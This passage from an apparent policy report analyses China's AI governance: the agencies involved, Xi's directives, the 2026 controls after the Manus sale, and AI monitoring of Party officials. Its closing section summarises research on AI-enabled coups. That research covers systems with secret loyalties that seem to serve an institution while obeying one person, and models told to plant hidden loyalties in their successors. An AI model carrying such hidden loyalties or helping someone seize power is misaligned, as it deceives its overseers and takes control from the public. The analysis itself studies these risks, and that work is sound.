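- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in factories. Its standards and testing bodies also do much of the technical work behind the internet regulator's rules.
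- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on long-term research and funds major national projects. It has had less to do with AI regulation since it became the office of Ding's commission.

The agency leading China's AI policy has changed. The science ministry coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, when the internet regulator had only a marginal role, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The release of ChatGPT in 2022 alarmed China's leaders about the American lead in AI. Sheehan reports that they apparently asked the planning agency to coordinate AI policy across the government but never announced this. He could not establish how the coordination works or how well.

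The planning agency has ties to several leaders. Ding supervises it within the State Council, under Premier Li Qiang. Vice Premier He Lifeng used to run it, and one of his protégés runs it now. The Cyberspace Administration is more directly connected to Xi, because his current chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the commission it serves. If Xi wanted to keep a particular model off the market, he could probably do it faster through Cai than through Ding.

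### From Xi's April 2025 remarks to a laboratory

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist from Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture, which the members discussed. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, wide use of AI in industry, and innovation led by companies. He also called AI's risks "unprecedented" and asked for new laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system.

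The summary named hardly any specific technologies beyond chips. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that it didn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, thought Xi had reinforced the existing safety policy without changing its direction.

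The industry ministry met on 3 June to turn the remarks into tasks, and several measures followed. The minister, Li Lecheng, presented the meeting as a response to Xi's "important instructions", according to *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025). Li had good reason to respond visibly, since his predecessor had lost the post months earlier, reportedly over suspected corruption.

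| Date | Who acted | What they fixed | What they left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Xi, at the Politburo | Self-reliance, wide use, control of risks | Budgets, technical designs and the choice of companies |
| 3 June 2025 | Industry ministry | Four areas of work: computing and models, use in factories, standards, support for companies | Which models to build and where to use them |
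| August 2025 | State Council | National targets for the use of AI | Detailed measures in each province and industry |
| November 2025 | Industry ministry | The subjects and rules of a project competition | Which projects to propose and how to carry them out |
| December 2025 | Eight agencies | A plan for AI in manufacturing, with 1,000 model enterprises | The names of the enterprises |

The State Council (2025) addressed its August "AI+" policy to every province and ministry. It called for more than 70% of the market to use smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Eight agencies, including the internet regulator, the planning agency and the education ministry, jointly issued the December plan, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

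The November competition was the step that reached individual laboratories. The ministry's notice, MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), cites Xi's instructions on AI in its first sentence. It then describes how to apply:

1. A company, university or research institute registers a project, alone or with up to four partners. Companies take part voluntarily.
2. Each province nominates up to 50 projects. Six provinces and cities that offer extra support, including Beijing and Guangdong, may add 20 more, and each large group of companies owned by the central government may nominate about five.
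3. The ministry chooses the finalists, which have up to two years to finish the work.
4. Outside specialists test the results, and the ministry picks the winners.

A laboratory at the end of this chain chooses, without an order from Xi, to compete for a task that officials justified by citing him. A provincial office decides whether to put the laboratory's project forward. The ministry also asked provinces to support the finalists with money and places to use their products, but let the provinces decide how much to provide.

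Some of the work that appears to follow from Xi's remarks was under way before he made them. Shanghai announced its own competition for general AI on 21 April, four days before the Politburo met. Officials who cite Xi's instructions may be carrying out a new order or giving more authority to an existing plan. Nobody had an obvious reason to refuse, either, because Xi's remarks were so broad that a ministry, a province and a company could each find something in them that it already wanted to do. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how officials would respond to a narrow order they thought dangerous.

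### The new national system

Xi told the Politburo to use the new national system, his policy of concentrating state, military and company resources on chosen technologies under Party direction. The Central Committee endorsed it at a plenum in October 2019, and a Party commission chaired by Xi defined it more fully in September 2022. In July 2026 Ding again called on scientists to use it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

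The name refers to the mobilisation that produced China's atomic bomb. In Mao's time the state supplied everything and usually gave each project to one research organisation. Under the new system, teams from different industries compete for projects, and companies and investors are supposed to cover more of the cost. Cheung gives the example of the Chang'e 4 Moon mission, for which officials accepted research bids from outside the space industry.

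About two dozen national research consortia now work this way, in fields such as industrial software and computing networks. Companies owned by the central government lead them, and universities, research institutes and private companies are members. According to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026), the head of the agency that supervises these state companies told them in February 2026 to become key providers of AI computing. The Party can give such instructions more directly to a state company than to a private one.

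Johnson emphasises that, under a 2025 government plan, private companies that join major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration of disputes. In exchange, they get better access to capital, contracts and state data. He expects companies such as DeepSeek to take on increasingly public duties, though this is more a forecast than a description of what DeepSeek does now.

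### AI in the 2026 to 2030 plan

The five-year plan published in March 2026 gives AI much more attention than the previous one. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research institute, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He and other specialists described the main provisions in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026):

- The state will build large computing clusters at national hubs and expand a network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity.
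- Central planners will coordinate where new data centres go, because many local governments built them without enough electricity or demand.
- Government bodies will buy more computing services and more Chinese technology.
- Officials will assemble national collections of data for training AI.
- Researchers will explore routes towards general-purpose AI.
- Leading companies will have more freedom to choose their technical approach, partners and spending in state-funded projects.

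The plan strengthens central control over where computing capacity goes, but gives leading companies more say over research methods. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown, links the companies' greater freedom to the old problem that state universities and institutes make many of China's discoveries, while companies know better what customers will buy. He also thinks the plan gives few specifics, and that much of its effect will therefore depend on which officials interpret it.

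### Xi's July 2026 speech and human control

Xi attended Shanghai's annual World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026, according to the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS (2026). Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in his speech he urged countries to encourage open-source AI and cooperation, keep AI secure and under human control at all times, protect cultural diversity, and strengthen global governance with an important role for the United Nations. Just before the conference, 29 countries had signed up to a new World AI Cooperation Organization founded by China.

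Xi's demand for human control gave the highest political backing to a concern that officials were already working on. Ding had made almost the same point in April, when he said that AI must always serve humanity and remain under its control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). In 2025 two bodies under the internet regulator published a safety framework that listed loss of human control among the extreme risks, and the framework now guides their work on technical standards.

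The demand for human control means that people must be able to stop an AI system, but it does not specify which people. Control by Xi, by the Standing Committee or by a company's engineers would all satisfy it. In Xinhua's summary, Xi named no agency to check compliance and nobody with the authority to shut a system down. He was also addressing an international audience, and much of the speech concerned relations between countries. The speech is better evidence of Chinese leaders' worry about losing control to machines than of how they would divide that control among themselves.

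### Party command or "managed pluralism"

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, thinks the Party is tightening its command over AI and has a more ambitious goal than it usually admits. The paper traces that goal from the 2017 plan, which included research on general AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the field's unknown frontiers. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two central ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city introduced measures to fund research, computing and data, and other local governments started their own programmes. Johnson thinks wide use of AI funds frontier research and wins public support for it, so the two goals reinforce each other.

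This is good evidence that the Chinese state funds research on AGI, but weaker evidence that AGI is central to its strategy. Johnson interprets the "AI+" targets as effectively a benchmark for applied AGI. But the smart devices that the policy promotes include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so sales of ordinary products could account for much of the progress towards the targets. Xi did not mention AGI in the published account of the 2025 session. The writer Johanna Costigan notes that the five-year plan refers to general-purpose AI only modestly and that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks the leadership believes it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely.

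Johnson's claim about command is better supported. The Party moved science policy from the State Council into one of its own commissions, and, as the Jamestown Foundation notes, it makes control of information a basic requirement in the design of Chinese AI. Companies cannot negotiate exemptions from the commission's authority or from the information requirement.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the same system as "managed pluralism". The state provides power stations, computing hubs, trained staff and a protected market for Chinese chips, while companies compete with one another, as do provinces and cities. Guangdong, for example, offered up to 50 million yuan to national innovation centres for AI and robotics, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Local governments have more reason to attract companies than to restrain them. This fits the finding in *Regulation in pursuit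 of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty* (Ma, 2024) that local AI rules mainly support the industry, while central rules both support and restrict it. China Electronics News reports an official count of more than 6,200 AI companies in China in 2025, far more than a few ministries could direct in detail.

Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management concludes that the state makes its preferred choices cheaper for companies, but does not tell them which AI models to build or which chips to use. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for Chinese products in government bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half the normal price for electricity. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was final, because it needed to do so to win large public contracts.

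Yu and Sun describe everyday decisions better than Johnson does, but companies keep their freedom only while the leadership allows it. In 2026, officials used stronger powers, including an order concerning the AI company Manus and new export controls. The 2020 crackdown showed that companies could not resist a determined regulator. If the leadership came to see one model as decisive for national power, it could quickly narrow the companies' choices.

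### Who can reach the models and computing centres

No public evidence shows that Xi's office has direct technical control of any major AI model or computing centre, such as credentials to change a model's training or shut it down without going through the company that runs it. The publicly known powers work through institutions. The Cyberspace Administration can stop a company from releasing a model, but that power does not give it the means to retrain one. The Party can remove the head of a state company, but the successor still needs the technical staff.

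Computing centres also have many owners. The industry ministry (MIIT) explained a plan to connect public computing resources in *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (June 2025). Local governments were building platforms to allocate the work, and telecoms companies had proposed ways to link the centres. The ministry wanted common standards and labels by 2026, so that users could find spare capacity and move their work to it. If this grows into a single national system, the people who run it could decide which projects get the computing they need, but no published document assigns that power to Xi's office.

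The lack of evidence means more for civilian AI than for military AI. Thousands of companies, officials and customers deal with the civilian system, so a direct line from Xi's office to a major company's models would be hard to hide. The armed forces could keep such an arrangement secret, and so could the special working groups of Ding's commission, whose members and subjects are unknown.

Xi's support for open-source AI also makes exclusive control harder. For example, anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). The Party could take over the company that made it and control later versions, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. If Xi died, a successor could take over his posts and replace Ding and Cai, but could not recall those copies either.

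## The 2026 controls on AI companies, staff and models

During 2026, Chinese officials moved to keep advanced AI inside the country. They cancelled the sale of an AI company to an American buyer, stopped some AI specialists from travelling, tightened the rules on overseas deals and proposed export controls on AI technology. Government departments announced the main measures, but press reports trace the first to a Party commission that Xi chairs.

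### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks for its users. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in China in 2022, launched it in March 2025, moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and closed its Chinese offices. The move let the company avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on exporting technology and capital (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta for a reported $2 billion. Manus has no AI model of its own and runs on Western ones, so China risked losing skilled people and agent software rather than a leading model. The sale also set an example that start-ups more important than Manus could follow.

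In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would check Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus against the rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, summoned Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, in March. On 27 April the agency posted a one-sentence notice that prohibited the foreign acquisition and told the parties to cancel it. It gave no reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). President Trump was due in Beijing within a month.

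The planning agency used the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. Many lawyers had expected officials to use export controls instead, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou describes the measures in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Even a minority stake counts as control if it lets the investor influence the company's decisions, staff or technology. An office inside the planning agency runs the reviews, which the agency and the commerce ministry lead jointly. A full review takes up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. Officials may then approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties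 to reverse a completed deal.

Officials had never publicly used this mechanism before, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, which raised two doubts about the order. The measures apply to investment inside China, but Meta had bought a Singapore company, and it was unclear how officials could enforce the order when neither Meta nor Manus was in China. On the first point, Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data come from, and give little weight to where it is registered.

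Manus's separation from Meta resolved the second doubt. Meta said that the purchase had complied with the law, and it had already absorbed Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). By June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told some users it would delete data they had created since the day of the sale. In September it was operating independently again under its founders, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported. Officials had some leverage because the founders could not leave China and some investors did business there, but nobody has published an account of what persuaded Meta.

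### Travel limits and the June rules on overseas deals

In March, while the review was still under way, officials barred Xiao and Ji from leaving China, according to anonymous sources cited in The Standard's *China blocks foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The legal basis is not public, but a clause in China's exit and entry law would fit the case. It lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving, without a criminal charge, if the departments think the departure could endanger national security or interests.

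The limits later spread beyond Manus. The Straits Times reported in a headline that China had expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. It is unclear which body approves trips or how many people need approval. Travel limits help officials keep researchers' knowledge in the country, which would be hard to do with export licences. They also make it harder for specialists to refuse to work for the state, since people who cannot leave China have fewer ways to avoid a project there.

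In early June the authorities issued rules that tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. The Manus order had relied on rules about foreign investment in China, which were an awkward fit for a Singapore company. The new rules would probably give officials a firmer basis for blocking the sale of the next start-up that moves abroad. Officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export control law.

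### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

The same report, published on 8 July, said that officials had discussed the models themselves with leading companies over the previous month, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu. The commerce ministry led the meetings and the planning agency attended. Three people familiar with the talks said that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One of the three said that officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

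According to a second report, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry also asked about stopping foreign users from downloading model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models online. Officials can order a company to cut off online customers, but the company can't stop customers from running weights they have already downloaded.

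American policy was one reason for the talks. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, including Mythos, which is built for cybersecurity work. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts had already suggested a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or inside China.

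### What the October proposals cover and exempt

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

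The list bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. The proposed bans include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. They also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI that helps people find security flaws would need an export licence.

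A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the exemptions in a published interview the same day. For AI technology they work roughly as follows:

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open-source release or academic papers | No control |
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) | No control |
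| A light version of a restricted model runs on the customer's own device | No control |
| A company releases restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud computers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A company installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Ordinary licence |

Existing open models would therefore stay available, but the developer of a future open release that contained restricted technology would have to apply for a licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost at once. Officials would then have advance notice of such releases and could later make the licensing procedure stricter. Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that officials are not stopping the flow of models now but are making clear that they could.

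One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, exporters must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies, and must also register any transfers already under way. The requirement covers the sale of a technology, a licence to use it abroad, and any change that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control. Registering a change of control would alert the commerce ministry to a sale like Manus's before it went through, provided the technology still had a Chinese owner.

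The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December, so the export bans and licences remain proposals, but the duty to register still applies.

### Who visibly decided

The planning agency gave the Manus order, and the commerce and science ministries issued the October proposals. The strongest evidence of a decision made above them concerns Manus. Shortly after the sale became public in December 2025, the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called it a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. The commission's opinion set off the review by several agencies, according to OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*, which summarises the Financial Times report that revealed the opinion. Senior Party leaders usually read the commission's reports themselves.

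The newspaper's sources were two people who learned of the commission's opinion afterwards, so they may not have known who wrote it or what Xi said. Their account does not show that Xi ordered the ban, or that the commission told the planning agency which law to use. Some officials worried that harsh measures would alarm the technology industry, but if any of them argued for letting Meta keep Manus, they did not succeed.

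No reliable report ties Xi or a central commission to the travel limits on other companies' staff, the June rules, the July talks or the October list. In the October announcement, the ministries say they acted "with approval" (经批准) but don't say whose. The approval most likely came from the State Council, because the Foreign Trade Law has long required the council's consent for temporary limits on technologies outside the list. If so, the decision went at least as high as the government headed by Li Qiang.

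### Routine work, an order from above or anticipation

The commerce ministry describes the October revision as routine and says the latest changes are not aimed at any country. There is some support for this. The commerce and science ministries have changed the list several times since 2001. A July 2025 revision, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added battery technologies, and 17 of the 40 new items have nothing to do with AI. Researchers cited in the newsletter Personal Learnings say the list is managed slowly and more reactively than strategically, which sounds more like a ministry catching up with industry than a leader's campaign. But the ministries required registration on the day they asked for comments, which suggests that they feared a rush of exports. The Manus case also hardly looks routine, because officials barred two founders from leaving the country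 and used a legal power they had never publicly used before.

An order from above explains the Manus case better. The commission's opinion came first, and several agencies then reviewed the same deal under different laws. The planning agency would also have taken a serious risk by cancelling an American company's purchase just before Trump's visit without senior approval. That approval could have come from Xi, Li Qiang or another member of the Standing Committee.

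The third possibility is that the ministries acted on what they thought Xi wanted, as agencies seem to have done in parts of the 2020 campaign against platforms. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for both openness and control, which gave the ministries something to work from. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. The October exemptions allow for both, and the spokesperson repeated Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control. The ministries had discussed limits on downloads before the speech, and three months after it they proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. They may have softened the plan because Xi had praised openness. But they had also been consulting companies that wanted to keep foreign users, and the July plans were never final.

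The evidence suggests that the decision on Manus was made at a high level, and that ministries worked out the later export rules within a general direction from the top. It doesn't show that Xi chose the 23 technologies or the exemptions, and he would have had little reason to.

The internal files could settle the matter. For Manus, the key document is the National Security Commission's opinion, including any note Xi wrote on it and the date the planning agency received it. A note with an instruction to stop the sale would prove that the order came from above, while a warning about lost technology alone would mean that the agency chose the remedy. For the October list, historians would need the ministries' first draft, their reasons for each item and the request for approval. If the AI items were in the ministries' work plans before the leadership took an interest, the routine explanation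 would be right. The evidence for anticipation would be that officials added or softened items after Xi's speech, citing his words, without being told to do so.

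## AI that watches officials, and whether it could replace them

While ministries tightened their control over China's AI companies, the Party's discipline inspectors were using AI to watch its own cadres. Today's systems compare records and flag odd ones, but people make the decisions. Some researchers think far more capable systems could do the work of officials and soldiers, so a leader would no longer need their cooperation. If so, AI could remove one of the few practical limits on Xi's power.

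### Zero Trust and the systems that followed

One early trial began in 2012. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Stephen Chen, South China Morning Post, 2019) describes Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Party's internal control bodies. It searched more than 150 protected government databases and mapped officials' ties to family and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bid for a government contract, the software estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when the estimate passed a set level.

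By early 2019 Zero Trust had helped catch 8,721 officials in about 30 counties and cities. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The trial covered about 1% of China's administrative area, and its total was about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million people the Party had disciplined nationally since 2012. These figures therefore don't show that Zero Trust did better than ordinary inspectors, though the trial areas may have had fewer officials than average.

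The researchers had chosen poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even so, Mayang county, Li county and Huaihua city, all in Hunan province, switched the system off. A discipline official in Ningxiang, whose office still used it, said his agency was under enormous pressure. Other officials objected that no law allowed a computer to read such sensitive databases.

Zhejiang province started a larger system in 2021 and extended it the next year under the central discipline commission's guidance. It links 153 government computer systems, according to Ma Jiangbo's *用AI查贪官* (2026), a column that quotes the commission's newspaper. Inspectors turned more than 1,000 past cases into over 300 rules, and the software checks new records against those rules.

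In the province's best-known case, the system rechecked old bidding records for a public lighting project in the city of Jiangshan. There were 26 bidders, and it flagged the winner's unusually high score. The paperwork was complete, so an ordinary check might have missed the problem. Investigators found that Feng Jiang, an official who managed state assets, had taken bribes to help fix the result. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in November 2025. The Standard reported that in early 2026 the planning agency and seven other bodies told officials across China to use AI to look for rigged bids, but only as a "reference" for the authorities that enforce the rules.

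Several other places have published results. The figures below come from Ma Jiangbo, from the discipline commission's newspaper (2026), and from an essay on a nationalist website that promotes the technology. Cowhig (2026) translated the essay in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*.

| Place | What the system checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | Local officials' use of power in 40 fields | 198,000 red alerts and 59,000 leads by August 2025 |
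| Wuhan | Funds for repairing housing | 260 alerts, 65 leads and 107 people under investigation |
| Jingmen | Records used in Party inspections | More than 3,900 suspicious entries and 85 leads |
| Chongqing | The "political ecology" of 255 Party committees | 323 warning notices |

About 30% of Zhejiang's red alerts became leads, compared with roughly 2% of Jingmen's suspicious entries. Zhejiang's inspectors say 73% of their alerts proved correct, so many of the correct ones probably concerned errors too small to pursue. All these figures come from organisations with a reason to advertise success.

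Chatbots have played a smaller part. In March 2025, discipline inspectors in Suihua, in north-east China, used DeepSeek's model to search records of old-age subsidies and found payments to three dead people, according to *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The search flagged 11 suspicious cases in all, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese local governments use AI to identify corruption*. RSIS also says DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, but it names no place or investigator, so that claim deserves little weight.

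At a meeting in January 2026, the discipline commission made a digital inspection system one of its priorities for the year, and Xi said inspectors must find new ways to detect corruption quickly and accurately. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, lists the projects under way: data centres, platforms that monitor how officials use their powers, and shared online workspaces for investigators. In June, however, the commission said it would build language models for this work only "cautiously". Ma Jiangbo explains that the law requires a person to be accountable for each decision to open a case or punish someone.

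### Who holds the data and who can stop an inquiry

China has no single national system for watching cadres. Zhejiang's system covers one province, and Wuhan's covers one kind of spending in one city. They share models and rules but have no common platform for handling cases. As Cowhig points out, the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal.

In Chongqing, 27 bodies, including the organisation and audit departments, send information to a system that the city's discipline commission runs under the leadership of the city's Party committee. The software scores 255 lower committees in districts, departments, state companies and universities, but not the city's own Party committee. The scoring headings include political leadership and ideological guidance, so the system comes closer to measuring loyalty than a check on bids does.

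An inquiry can fail at several points before it reaches a powerful person:

- The department that owns the records can withhold or falsify them. A discipline official in Xiushui county told Chen that nobody wanted to hand over data for Zero Trust, though officials usually did so under pressure.
- A local government can switch the system off, as the three in Hunan did.
- Inspectors can ignore an alert, because the software cannot open a case.
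- Party leaders can intervene. A local discipline commission answers to the Party committee at its own level as well as to the commission above it.

The last of these matters most at the top. Inspectors already have to protect Xi's core status, and in a July 2026 People's Daily article the discipline commission also told them to strictly follow the rules on asking for instructions and reporting back. An alert about a Standing Committee member would therefore need people willing to pass it upwards, and they would have no one to whom they could safely report an alert about Xi.

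Most of the published cases involve people far below that level, such as a village finance administrator and the deputy head of a nursing home. The most senior person is Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC. Investigators used data analysis to trace his foreign dealings. So far, AI monitoring has mainly strengthened higher Party bodies against lower ones. There is no published account of Xi's own office having direct access to the databases.

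### Why a leader needs supporters

Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, explains why a dictator has to keep some people satisfied. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A challenger tries to lure coalition members away with a better offer, but cannot credibly promise to keep them after taking power, because other members of the selectorate could replace them.

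Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of spoils to share each year, a coalition of 200 and a selectorate of 2,000. Each supporter can receive 5 units. Someone who helps a challenger win has a 10% chance (200 in 2,000) of a place in the new coalition, so they can expect an average of only 0.5 units a year afterwards. If the leader can rule with 50 supporters instead, each can receive 20 units, but the chance of a place under a successor falls to 2.5%.

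The model also gives the least that the leader must pay. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, states the general condition. Without public goods such as roads and schools, and with each unit worth the same to everyone, it becomes:

z / (1 − δ) ≥ ẑ + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (W / S) × z

Here z is what the leader pays each supporter every year, and ẑ is the most a challenger can offer in the first year. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received next year. The left side is the value of staying loyal, and the right side is the value of changing sides. The last row of the table uses δ = 0.5.

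| | Coalition of 200 | Coalition of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the 1,000 units | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of a place under a successor | 10% | 2.5% |
| Expected yearly payment under a successor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly loss after changing sides | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Least the leader must pay in total | 526 | 506 |

Cutting the coalition by three quarters saves the leader only 20 units, but it leaves each remaining supporter with about four times as much to lose. On this account, a leader who used AI to replace supporters would gain more in security than in money. The full Central Committee has about 200 members, but nobody outside the leadership knows how many of them Xi needs.

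The calculation assumes that loyal supporters can count on keeping their places. Zeilberger drops this assumption, noting that leaders such as Mao and Xi have purged their own circles. If supporters are as unsure of their future under the leader as under a challenger, the leader has to match the challenger's whole offer, which in the example above is all 1,000 units. Monitoring software could therefore help a leader by reliably picking out disloyal officials, which would reassure the loyal ones. But if it flagged people unpredictably, everyone would have less reason to stay loyal.

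### When colleagues can still punish a leader

In selectorate theory, a supporter who gets a better offer can change sides. The political scientist Milan Svolik pays more attention to the danger of doing so. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he argues that a dictator who shares power with allies is always tempted to take more. The allies can't see everything the dictator does, and their only real punishment is a rebellion that may fail. By taking power in small steps, the dictator may reach a point where rebellion is no longer a credible threat. Svolik calls a regime "contested" before that point and "established" after it. Regular meetings and fixed terms help the allies notice a broken promise while there is still time to act.

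AI surveillance could make a power grab safer for the leader by making a revolt less likely to succeed. Suppose a Politburo member receives 5 units of benefit a year and expects a power grab to cut this to 2. A successful revolt would restore the 5 units, while a failed one would leave the member with nothing. Revolt is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the leader's software monitors calls, travel and bank accounts closely enough to cut that chance from 50% to 30%, the leader can safely take the 3 units.

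Monitoring could also help officials check their leader. If every member of the Standing Committee could see who had changed the access rights to a national AI system, they might catch a power grab early. But one person could change those rights without any public announcement, whereas colleagues could hardly miss an attempt to end term limits or cancel a Party Congress. Xi's colleagues let him openly drop several of Deng's rules, so they might well do nothing about a hidden technical change.

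### What happens if AI does the officials' work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse or obstruct an order. AI that could fully replace these people might be designed to obey one person. A leader with such AI would not need to bargain with them, and could eventually replace even close allies.

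The report also describes "secret loyalties", in which a system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, and the danger of a few people having exclusive access to the best AI. As of April 2025, according to the report, all of this required AI far more advanced than what existed. The report is mainly about coups, including in democracies, but Xi already holds China's top offices. The question in China is whether AI could replace the people he relies on to exercise the power of those offices. The answer may differ from one part of the state to another.

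**Administration.** In February 2025 the Party secretary of Zhengzhou told city officials to use models such as DeepSeek in analysis and decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation found that local agencies were leading the adoption of DeepSeek, while the central government had not said whether it would adopt it. Officials still do the work with help from these tools, but future systems might issue permits, move money and inspect the results themselves. Xi would then no longer face the quiet delays that local officials now use to weaken policies they dislike. China had more than 50 million people on the government payroll in 2016, so even partial automation would change how much a leader could get done.

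AI already helps police to recognise faces, track phones and censor posts. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to let a government use powers that it now lacks the staff to use fully, for example by enforcing minor laws selectively against opponents. This is the most plausible of their claims for China in the near term, because it needs no robots and the data already exist. But it would strengthen whoever commanded the police, which could be a security minister or a successor as easily as Xi.

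In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will, because nobody wants to end up on the losing side. A plotter therefore doesn't need most of the army. A tenth of an automated force might be enough if it were loyal to one person and the rest did nothing in a crisis. Xi could also argue for programming weapons to obey him by citing the army's own rules, which already make him, as chairman of the Military Commission, responsible for all its work. But Davidson's claim is about machines that can fully replace soldiers, and the drones and planning tools that armies use now still need people to supply, repair and command them.

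Once AI can do AI research, the head of a project could dismiss most of the researchers and order one generation of models to build hidden loyalties into the next. According to the report, company executives are best placed to do this. That is as much a threat to Xi as an opportunity, because the engineers and managers who train China's models work for companies or state institutes. Competition among Chinese companies and the open models they release also help prevent a monopoly, though a single national project would remove much of that protection.

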